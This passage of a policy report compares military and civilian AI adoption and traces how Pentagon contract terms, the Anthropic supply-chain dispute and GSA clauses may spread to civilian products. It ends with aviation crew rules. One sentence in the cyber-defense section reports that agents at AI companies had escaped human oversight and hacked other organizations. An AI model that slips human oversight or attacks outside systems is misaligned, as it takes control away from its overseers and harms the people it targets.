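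The public got ChatGPT in November 2022, three years before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. Some staff got a chatbot sooner, when the Air Force began offering an experimental one called NIPRGPT in June 2024. Still, the military was adopting a product that civilians already knew. In its announcement, the Pentagon promoted its version of ChatGPT as a "familiar commercial experience."

The military has also begun to try AI in purchasing. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) reports that three of the Army's contracting centers started testing prototypes in January 2026. One prototype helps staff prepare the documents they need before they can buy something, though a contracting officer still signs the contract. Insurers and law firms also use AI for this kind of drafting.

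### Software

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the Army asked companies to propose AI coding tools for tens of thousands of military and civilian programmers. Officials said these programmers had no standard access to tools "commonplace in the commercial sector," and that this gap slowed the delivery of important software. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for 'tens of thousands' of users*, they wanted both tools that suggest code inside the programmer's editor and *agents*, programs that carry out a series of steps with little help. The tools had to run even on networks with no outside connection and mark which code the AI had written.

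GitHub had put its Copilot coding assistant on general sale in June 2022, nearly four years earlier. In a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, about half of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. Respondents chose to take part, so the true share may be lower, but it would have to be far lower to change the comparison with the military.

Officials who want money for new tools have a reason to make the gap sound wide. They also wrote only that programmers lacked *standardized* access across the department, and some units already had their own tools. But militaries rarely say in public documents that they are behind, and the statement fits the dates.

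The Army canceled this call in full on April 20, so the Pentagon did not buy the tools through it. The notice, Army Contracting Command's *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), gives no reason. The Army may have found another way to buy the tools or changed its mind. In March, it had revised the call to include a statement about its own use of AI in reviewing the proposals, so it was already handing AI a small part of the decision about which companies to hire.

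### Logistics

The military was an early user of AI for planning transport. While the United States was moving its forces to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991, planners began to use DART, a scheduling program funded by DARPA, to arrange transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, loads of cargo and people at a time. By DARPA's own later estimate, DART alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI over thirty years. DART was a useful AI program at a time when Ruttan's readers would have known the field mostly for its disappointments.

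The Marine Corps also flew cargo by uncrewed helicopter before civilian companies did much of it. Between 2011 and 2014, two K-MAX helicopters carried about 4.5 million pounds of supplies in Afghanistan, keeping trucks off roads where bombs might kill the drivers. No comparable civilian business in uncrewed cargo helicopters grew out of this, probably because few civilian shippers face roadside bombs.

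Commercial companies have since gone much further. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. The delivery company UPS has used software since the 2010s to choose the order of its drivers' stops, which drivers used to decide themselves. Both companies repeat the same task millions of times a day, so a small saving each time pays for the system. An army doesn't move enough goods in peacetime to justify such a system, and in wartime it can't rely on the roads, the weather or the network staying the same.

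### Cyber defense

The newest claim to a military lead comes from Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's computer networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen people under a colonel, to build AI agents. The agents started with a few jobs, such as data engineering. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that by October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams have a few dozen members and hunt for intruders in military networks.

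Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described how it delegates work to AI agents. The agents first work in a sandbox, an isolated system where mistakes can't do damage. Human operators check their work, retrain them, and over time let them into the Army's real network. Each agent starts with narrow powers, like a new recruit. Eubank said that the command would then "incrementally reduce the guardrails," and that no agent had yet strayed.

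This is more a plan than a result. Mapping out a team falls short of replacing one, and Eubank didn't say how many intrusions the agents had found or how often a person had overruled them. He is also the only source on how well the agents behave. Still, his statement that none has strayed means more than it might have a year earlier, because by the time he made it, agents at leading AI companies had escaped human oversight and hacked other organizations.

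Civilian companies have delegated parts of this work for much longer. Spam filters and antivirus programs block messages and files without human approval, and in 2025 Microsoft introduced agents that sort through reports of suspicious e-mail. The Army also buys from the same industry. More than a hundred companies offered to build Project Griffin, a separate group of agents to defend the Army's networks, and by October the Army had narrowed them to two. The Army therefore does not have better technology than civilian companies, but it may be ahead in assigning a whole team's roles to agents and in having a procedure for expanding their powers. A bank's security department could copy that procedure, though so far the task force has shared its tools with other military cyber agencies.

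DARPA has influenced civilian cyber defense more directly. In 2023 it announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, so any company can use them. DARPA provided a difficult task and prize money, much as it had for driverless vehicles, and commercial AI companies supplied the models.

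### Targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to use software to find vehicles and people in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map. It marks possible targets and helps staff pass chosen ones to units that can strike them. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said in May 2025 that the system had more than 20,000 active users, though he did not say how often someone had to use it to count as active.

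Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps wanted to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or reject, which would give each person 72 seconds per target if all 20 did nothing else. The comparison with 2003 is imperfect because the corps developed its method largely in exercises, where the staff are not under fire and their mistakes don't kill anyone.

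A person still approves each strike, so the system's role is formally advisory. The value of that approval depends on the system's accuracy and on how much time the person has. Officers told Katrina Manson of Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow.

The most serious evidence about how people approve AI recommendations comes from Gaza. In 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants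 and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' accounts are accurate, they formally approved the attacks but in practice let Lavender choose the targets.

Civilian companies were generally the first to let software pick individuals out of large sets of records. Banks have used neural networks to spot suspicious card payments since the early 1990s, and such systems now decline purchases before anyone has looked at them. The military is ahead in doing this where an error can kill someone and where the data come from many kinds of sensors at once. Police and border agencies are the most likely to want the same capability. Palantir sells software to hospitals and manufacturers as well as the military, so it could transfer methods between them, but nobody has shown that it has transferred the practice of approving a machine's choices in seconds.

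### Drones and ground robots

A pilot still steers most small attack drones in Ukraine by video over a radio link. Russian jamming often breaks the link as the drone gets close to its target, so Ukrainian companies developed software that locks onto a target the pilot has picked and flies the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of successful attacks from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. An army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average at a 15 percent success rate, and between one and two at 75 percent.

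These percentages are wartime estimates from people close to the fighting, not from controlled trials, and manufacturers have reason to overstate them. The estimated saving is large enough that armies would want the software even if the true figure were much smaller.

Ground robots have replaced soldiers in dangerous places, but people still make most of the decisions. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely operated ground and air vehicles and no infantry. Most ground robots in the war bring supplies forward or carry the wounded back.

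Civilian vehicles are more autonomous than military ones. A Waymo taxi, developed partly thanks to DARPA's races, drives itself through a whole trip in ordinary traffic. Several hundred thousand spraying drones made by the Chinese company DJI follow planned routes over farmers' fields. Ukraine's drone industry began with cheap civilian camera drones and parts for racing drones.

Some of this technology may return to civilian use improved. A drone that can navigate by camera when it loses GPS would be useful for inspecting tunnels or flying between tall buildings. Auterion, which makes software for commercial and military drones, said in 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Orders that large could make the parts cheaper for civilian buyers too. But in war the software takes over the decision of how to finish an attack, which has no civilian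 equivalent.

### China

Most of the public evidence suggests that China's armed forces are also behind civilian developers, even though the country has a policy of military-civil fusion. Defense Acquisition Magazine describes this policy as government access to all militarily useful information, including that of private companies. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work, from a version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download.

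Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined more than 2,800 AI-related Chinese military contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies were still the biggest winners, but many contracts went to universities and younger private companies. Contract notices are much better evidence of what a military has ordered than of whether soldiers use it. In an earlier study, Bresnick read 59 articles by Chinese defense specialists, who worried that their forces lacked good data, reliable networks and ways of testing AI before trusting it. China has also not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat record comparable to Ukraine's.

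The Chinese state did pull commercial AI forward in facial recognition, but mainly as a buyer of police systems.

### Task by task

The table compares the armed forces with civilian organizations as of October 2026. A "lead" means a military has gone further than civilians in a way civilians might have reason to copy.

| Task | Who adopted AI first | What people have handed over | Quality of the evidence | Is there a military lead that could pull civilians? |
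|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Civilians, by one to three years | Drafting and summarizing in both sectors; a person signs | Good on dates, poor on how much people use it | No |
| Software | Civilians, by up to four years | Writing code in both, with wider use of agents in companies | Good: the Pentagon's own notice and surveys of programmers | No |
| Logistics | The military in large-scale transport planning; companies in warehouses and delivery | Routes and warehouse movements in companies; mainly planning in the military | Good on history, thin on current military use | Not any more |
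| Cyber defense | Companies in automatic blocking; the Army possibly in planning whole teams of agents | Blocking in companies; supervised work by agents in the Army | Weak on Army agents, which only their commander has described; good on DARPA's contest | Possibly, in methods for supervising agents and in tools DARPA paid for |
| Targeting | The military, though banks automated choices about individuals earlier | Finding and ranking targets; a person approves, sometimes within seconds | Fair: officials, officers and journalists, with little independent testing | Yes, but mainly for police and border agencies |
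| Uncrewed vehicles | Companies in driverless taxis and farm drones; the military in flying through jamming | All of the driving in some taxis; the final approach in some attack drones | Good on taxis, fair on drones | Yes for navigation and cheap parts, no for driving |

Ruttan's forecast therefore looks right about where the technology comes from, but it leaves open who will be the lead user. In cyber defense, targeting and drones, the military has needs that most civilians don't have yet, and it is adapting commercial AI to meet them. The military will be a lead user in von Hippel's sense only if civilians come to share those needs. This is most likely in cyber defense, because a hospital may face the same attackers as an army and have just as little time to respond.

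Secrecy makes the military entries less certain than the civilian ones. GenAI.mil covers only unclassified work, and commanders tend to announce programs that are going well. Some armed forces may already delegate more to AI than they admit, and if so, the table understates their lead. But a secret lead influences civilian industry less, as Gross found with wartime patents, unless contractors or former soldiers bring the methods with them.

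## What do military AI contracts require of suppliers that also serve civilians?

The Pentagon buys much of its AI from companies that also sell to civilians, so a term in a military contract can change the products that banks and hospitals buy, as the COBOL rule did. A contract term on AI will spread to civilian products only if it applies to the companies that build the models and those companies find it cheaper to sell one product to both markets than to sell two.

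### How a contract term travels

If the Army wants software that schedules truck repairs, it publishes a *solicitation* that describes the software and lists the required contract terms. Companies bid for the contract, and the winner, called the *prime contractor*, must follow those terms. But the prime contractor might rent a language model from a second company and run it on a third company's servers. The Army has no contract with either of those companies, so it adds a *flow-down clause*, a term that the prime contractor must also impose on its subcontractors.

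The model's developer can accept the term, ask for more money or refuse. If it refuses, the prime contractor has to find another model or give up the work. A small software firm has little power over a large AI developer, but it is still responsible to the government for what the developer does. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor may have to report model changes that it can learn about only from the model's provider.

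Flow-down is harder still with *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A contractor that downloads one may never have signed an agreement with the developer. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called flow-down obligations unworkable for open-weight developers in comments on a civilian clause.

### One product or two

A developer that accepts a military term can build it into the product it sells to everyone or keep a separate military version. One product is cheaper when

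kN + L < S,

where N is the number of civilian customers, k is the yearly cost of giving each of them the military's feature, L is the income lost from civilians who dislike the feature, and S is the yearly cost of a separate version.

Civilians are more likely to inherit a military record-keeping rule than a military permission for a model to do more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 50,000 civilian customers and the Pentagon wants a log of which model produced each answer. Giving civilians the log would cost $2 a year per customer, or $100,000 in total, and nobody minds it. A separate version without the log would need a team costing $1 million a year, so the company gives everyone the log. Now suppose the Pentagon wants a model that never refuses a request, and schools and hospitals paying $5 million a year would leave if they got the same one. The company would then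 pay for the separate version.

The cost of a separate version depends on what has to differ. A company can sell the same model under two sets of written terms for little more than legal fees. Changing a filter that blocks certain answers costs somewhat more. If the company has trained the model to refuse certain requests, it may have to train and test a second model and then update both.

### The January 2026 memoranda

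On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued three memoranda. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, treats them as one agenda for AI, data and innovation. The AI strategy memorandum contains the terms on permitted use (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." A *usage policy* is a supplier's list of what customers may not do with its product. Some of these policies limit what customers may delegate to a model, such as by forbidding them to let it select and attack people without human approval.

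Under Hegseth's term, the Pentagon would still have to follow the law but not the supplier's policy. Since 2012, its own rules have also required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." But the department can rewrite its own policies, and Hegseth ordered its AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum.

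Most of Hegseth's other orders reward speed. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The department must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must make this a primary criterion when they choose suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Future funding for AI projects depends mainly on their use and their effect on missions, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

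These orders call for military staff to automate more and for suppliers not to obstruct them. They don't call for removing limits from civilian products. But the 30-day target makes a separate military model more expensive, because the supplier must finish and test it almost as soon as it releases the public one. A supplier might prefer to build one model with few built-in refusals and add filters for civilian customers.

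Hegseth also ordered program managers to insist on systems in which another company can replace a component without the prime contractor's help. If suppliers build their civilian systems the same way, a hospital, for example, could change its AI model without replacing everything around it. Second sourcing gave chip buyers a similar freedom to switch suppliers.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of them. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* recounts the dispute as Anthropic describes it in its court petition. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, then insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance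 of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the following dates from the court's opinion. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept the term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

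The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces may carry out. Defending the designation on CNBC on November 20, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms forbid using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If the petition is accurate, Anthropic had already offered to drop those restrictions, and the two sides disagreed only over the two narrower ones.

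### What the designation required of other contractors

The government usually applies this label to companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Its practical effect comes from flow-down, meaning that a contractor that may not use Claude in its Pentagon work must also check for Claude in what its suppliers provide.

The ban on Claude is narrower than many headlines suggested. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that a contractor does not have to remove Claude until a contracting officer directs it to in writing. After that, the contractor may not supply Claude to the department, build it into a product for the department or use it to perform the contract. It can generally keep using Claude in unrelated commercial work.

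A company that uses Claude only in its civilian work must be able to show that it has kept that work separate from its military contracts. It has to make a "reasonable inquiry" before it promises that a bid involves no banned product, check a federal database for new orders and report any violation. An aircraft maker whose engineers write software for both airliners and bombers might find it easier to drop Claude everywhere. That would affect civilian industry, but mostly through a change of supplier, since the engineers could automate just as much with another company's model.

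It is unclear how often this has happened. Anthropic claims the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) stresses that this is the company's own estimate. The estimate also doesn't separate military customers from civilian ones.

### The courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under that law. She found that the department had violated the First Amendment because it wanted to make a public example of the company.

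The other law, from 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person." On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling a product, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. The department had skipped the advance notice the law requires, but the majority decided that notice would not have changed the result.

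Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. The government urged the court on November 18 to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the request was still pending and the designation was still in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018, but three cases are a small sample.

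If the ruling stands, it will matter most for limits that developers train into their models. The majority accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to leave such limits out of the model it sells to everyone, or to pay for a second model without them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could use the same law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operations.

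Anthropic did not give in, however. Its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, while its public share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion. A company with that much civilian business can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a small firm that sells mostly to defense contractors probably can't.

### Did civilian agencies adopt the same term?

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges purchases for much of the federal government. In March 2026, the month of the Anthropic designation, it released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose." The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests because of its supplier's "discretionary policies," but would not have required the supplier to retrain it. It would also have overridden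 the supplier's own terms and made the prime contractor responsible for the developer's compliance.

This would have carried the Pentagon's term into civilian government. If a developer required a person to review any decision to stop someone's welfare payments, for example, an agency could have ignored that condition wherever the law allowed. GSA was likely following the Pentagon, given the wording and timing. But GSA also relied on White House memoranda about buying AI, so both may have been following the same political leadership.

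Industry objected strongly to GSA's proposed AI contract clause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA published a new draft on June 17. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that commented on both drafts with other civil-liberties organizations, credits GSA with removing the provision that would have required outputs for all lawful purposes. Complaints about other parts continued through the summer, with objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

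GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of that model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause excludes models that contractors use only for their own office work. Its requirements extend to subcontractors that handle government data while they design, develop, deploy or run the model. The clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where the two conflict, and the government can suspend use of the model at any time.

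The final clause also requires suppliers to provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability, as MeriTalk reports in *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If a model works through several steps, the product must show a summary of the steps it records. The clause makes oversight possible but does not require officials to read the summary. Banks and insurers could use the same records when a customer disputes a decision, so this is the GSA term most likely to appear in civilian products.

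Another part of the GSA clause restricts the reuse of government data. Such reuse seems to have helped China's facial-recognition companies make commercial products. The clause forbids suppliers to train models on government data unless the contract allows it, and the government owns whatever a supplier builds specially for it. But the final version lets companies keep general improvements in their abilities that don't derive from that data. An American supplier can therefore reuse what its engineers learn from a government contract, but usually not the data itself.

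Suppliers must also disclose whether they have changed a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, which seems to include changes made to comply with the EU's AI Act. The disclosure rule does not forbid such changes, but some companies may worry that American officials will count them against their bids.

### "Unbiased AI" moves the other way

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. That December the White House budget office turned the order into contract requirements in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). Agencies had to include them in all new purchases of language models and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its buyers in May.

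The Pentagon followed on October 20 with three templates. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes one for choosing which documents to demand, one for solicitations and one for contracts. According to MeriTalk, a supplier has 15 business days to respond after the department notifies it in writing about an answer that seems to break the rules, and the requirements extend to subcontractors. Military buyers can adjust the wording to the risk of each purchase.

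Here a government-wide rule entered military buying, so this is not a case of the military leading. The budget office's memorandum does not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there (The Vanguard USA, 2026). GSA had by then softened its own version, and under its final clause suppliers need only make "reasonable efforts" to keep models accurate and objective.

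The templates require suppliers to document more, but not to automate more or to put a person in charge of any decision. A supplier may have to explain how it trained and tested a model, what filters it uses and what its acceptable use policy forbids. The Pentagon may therefore ask suppliers to list restrictions that Hegseth has told it not to accept.

Civilian customers could also be affected. A developer might publish the documents for everyone, since it has already paid to write them. Or it might adjust the answers of its only model to avoid a dispute over neutrality, so that a newspaper or school would get the adjusted model too. The law firm Fox Rothschild advised contractors, in *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), to demand the same documentation from developers. This advice doesn't show that developers have changed anything for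 their other customers. The firm also noted that several states had passed their own transparency laws, so it would be hard to attribute any change to federal buying alone.

### Code that AI writes

The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software," in force since September 8, 2026, urges its organizations to use AI to modernize software and deliver it faster (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). It also classes AI-generated code as "unverified input." Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety.

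Software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and important datasets they used, much as they already keep a list of a program's components. They may not put non-public Pentagon code into AI services that the department hasn't approved. Officials want contracts for approved services to bar suppliers from training outside models on the department's data or prompts.

The instruction binds Pentagon organizations directly and outside companies through their contracts. A software company that also serves banks might apply the same review to all its code, because running two procedures can cause mistakes. But careful companies already review AI-written code, so the Pentagon may be copying good commercial practice. In October 2026 the instruction was barely a month old, too recent to have had a visible effect on civilian software.

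Its safeguards are also less secure than those in a law, because they come from department policy and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive them for an urgent project.

### Cybersecurity certification

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies to far more firms than any of these AI terms. It checks whether suppliers protect sensitive but unclassified information that they handle for the Pentagon, such as drawings of aircraft parts. Contractors already had to follow security rules, but the Pentagon had mostly relied on their own statements that they complied. In November 2025 the Pentagon began requiring a CMMC status to win contracts.

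At Level 1, a firm confirms each year that it meets 15 basic requirements, such as controlling who can log in. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and most firms at that level will need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 more, which government assessors check.

In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that CMMC would cover about 221,000 companies, with roughly 139,000 at Level 1, 81,000 at Level 2 and 1,500 at Level 3. A second rule in 2025 raised the total to about 338,000. Both totals are forecasts for when the program is fully running, which the 2025 schedule put in late 2028. The Pentagon also estimated that a small firm would pay about $105,000 over three years for the outside assessment at Level 2 and related paperwork, not counting the security measures themselves.

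The number is so large because the requirement also applies to subcontractors. A prime contractor must make sure that each subcontractor has the required status before giving it protected information, so a ten-person machine shop may need certification to make one bracket. Contracts solely for ordinary off-the-shelf products are exempt, so a company can sell its standard software to the Pentagon without certification.

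CMMC requires suppliers to do more security checks but does not specify how much they should automate. It may slow some uses of AI, because a firm can't put a protected drawing into an ordinary public chatbot without breaking the rules. Civilian customers benefit if a machine shop secures its whole network, but they gain little if it puts its military work on a few separate computers, which the rules allow and which is often cheaper. The Pentagon's estimates include the costs to suppliers but not how many choose each option.

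Compliance with the program may also become easier. Harper mentions that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, discussed reducing the compliance burden at an August 2026 event on "reframing CMMC."

### Do military buyers raise standards or lower them?

The case for raising these requirements starts with the military's self-interest. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies military AI, argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that armed forces need rules so that their weapons work as intended. In 2003 the Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing crew members, partly because its operators didn't understand what the automation was doing. The military lost trust in Patriot and effectively stopped using it for the rest of the invasion of Iraq.

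A buyer with that experience may pay for tests that no civilian would pay for. If the supplier then fixes a fault in a model that everyone uses, civilians benefit for free, much as airlines benefited from years of military work on jet engines. Scharre also argues that slow purchasing, bureaucracy and a culture that resists change hold up military AI, rather than ethical rules. If he is right, the Pentagon could adopt AI much faster while keeping its safeguards.

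The argument that military contracts lower suppliers' standards rests largely on Hegseth's memorandum. The memorandum rewards frequent use and fast deployment, and its board can set aside safeguards that aren't in a statute. If officials judge projects by how often people use them, a program that asks a person to confirm every step will look worse than one that doesn't. A supplier that learns to win Pentagon contracts by leaving out such checks may leave them out of its civilian products too. Test results may also stay secret, and civilians would then get the product without learning about its faults.

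The written requirements support the first case more than the politics around them suggest. Suppliers must keep records, report incidents and protect data, and they can extend most of these measures to civilian customers at little cost. They can also easily keep permission for any lawful use of a model in a separate contract. A limit trained into a model that military and civilian customers share is harder to separate, and the appeals court has now allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier over such a limit. GSA's first draft shows that a military permission can enter civilian government without a new law. That draft failed largely because software companies objected, and they may not object to a looser rule that saves them money.

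## Have civilian limits survived where the military was exempt from them?

The last of the five claims, that civilian limits give way, is hard to test on AI because most legal limits on AI decisions are only a few years old. But some older limits restricted civilians for decades while armed forces continued the forbidden practice. Four examples are the two-pilot rule for airliners, the American ban on supersonic flight over land, the phase-out of ozone-depleting solvents, and the rule that a drone's pilot must be able to see it.

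These four cases were hand-picked. All are well documented, and three come from aviation, where regulators keep unusually good records, so the proportion of limits that survived is weak evidence about limits in general. Only the airline and drone cases concern delegation. The other two are useful because military practice affected the civilian rule in ways that could also happen with AI.

### Two pilots in an airliner

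The two-pilot rule for American airlines dates from 1964. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets the minimum at two pilots, one of them in command. The copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, had the same wording when it was checked in February 2026.

Fighter pilots have flown alone since the First World War. Airlines can't easily use their example to argue for single-pilot flights, because a fighter pilot can eject and has no passengers. The Air Force's KC-46 tanker is a closer comparison because Boeing developed it from the 767 airliner. It normally flies with a pilot, a copilot and a boom operator, who steers the refueling pipe.

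Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's tankers and transports, wanted to know whether the KC-46 could fly with one pilot in a war, when it might be short of crews. Aviation Week's *USAF Exploring Solo Pilot Operations For KC-46* reported that the command was reviewing a waiver request but had not approved it. The War Zone's *KC-46 Pegasus Tanker Flies With A Single Pilot At The Controls* reported that a tanker from McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas made two flights with one pilot and one boom operator on October 25, 2022.

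According to Air Mobility Command, the crew stayed in military test airspace, accompanied by a second KC-46 with a full crew of experts. They only circled the airfield on the first flight, then flew a whole mission, including refueling, on the second. An instructor pilot was on board throughout as a safety observer, so the aircraft always had at least two people who could fly it. The flights tested a proposed procedure and were not a standing approval of smaller crews. Hadley (2022), in *KC-46 Flies Without Co-Pilot as AMC Explores Limited Aircrew Operations*, also presents them as part of a push to study smaller crews.

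At about the same time, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was studying two ways to reduce airliner crews. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly during the cruise while the other rested. In *single-pilot operations*, the airliner would have only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA's stated reasons were continuing technological progress, the development of autonomous drones and the needs of the aviation industry.

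*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents research on reduced-crew flights, completed for EASA in June 2025. The research found that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (quoted in AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). EASA paused the work. By that January, it had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025). Before EASA reconsiders, cockpits will need systems that monitor the pilot's health, manage workload, detect security threats and take over safely in an emergency (AVweb, *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*).

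The pilot's health shows why this is difficult. Aviation doctors commonly use a "1 percent rule," under which an airline pilot may keep flying if the chance of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 percent a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance in any one hour is about 1.1 in a million. Suppose that takeoff, landing and other critical phases take up a tenth of flying time, and that the other pilot fails to take over in one out of a hundred of those emergencies. The chance of a crash from this cause, per hour of flight, is then

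1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in a billion. With one pilot and an aircraft that can't land itself, every collapse ends in a crash, and the risk is a thousand times higher. Over 50 million flight hours a year, which is less than the world's airlines fly, that would mean more than 50 crashes a year instead of one every 17 years or so. The true figure would be lower, because most pilots are healthier than the rule requires, and a resting colleague could often reach the controls in time. But a machine would have to make up most of the difference.

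It is hard to prove from military flying that a machine keeps crashes rare. After T hours without a crash, the most that can be said with 95 percent confidence is that the crash rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing a rate below one crash per million hours would take three million hours without a crash. A hundred tankers, each flying 500 hours a year with one pilot, would need 60 years to fly that many.

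Pilots' unions also defend the rule. ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, argues in *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* that smaller crews would prevent pilots from resting on long flights, which now carry extra pilots for that purpose. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, publicized EASA's finding as proof that the idea had stalled. Still, unions can't keep a crew member on board indefinitely. American pilots had long fought to keep a flight engineer as the third person in the cockpit, but in 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new jets. Their union gave way, and flight engineers gradually disappeared from new airliners. The unions' position is much stronger in 2026 because the regulator's own study supports it.

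American law defers to military practice in one narrow case. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lets certain large aircraft and jets with special certificates fly without a second pilot if a branch of the armed forces permitted it. This mostly benefits owners of retired military jets, who generally may not carry paying passengers. The exception has not been extended to airlines.

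### Supersonic flight over land

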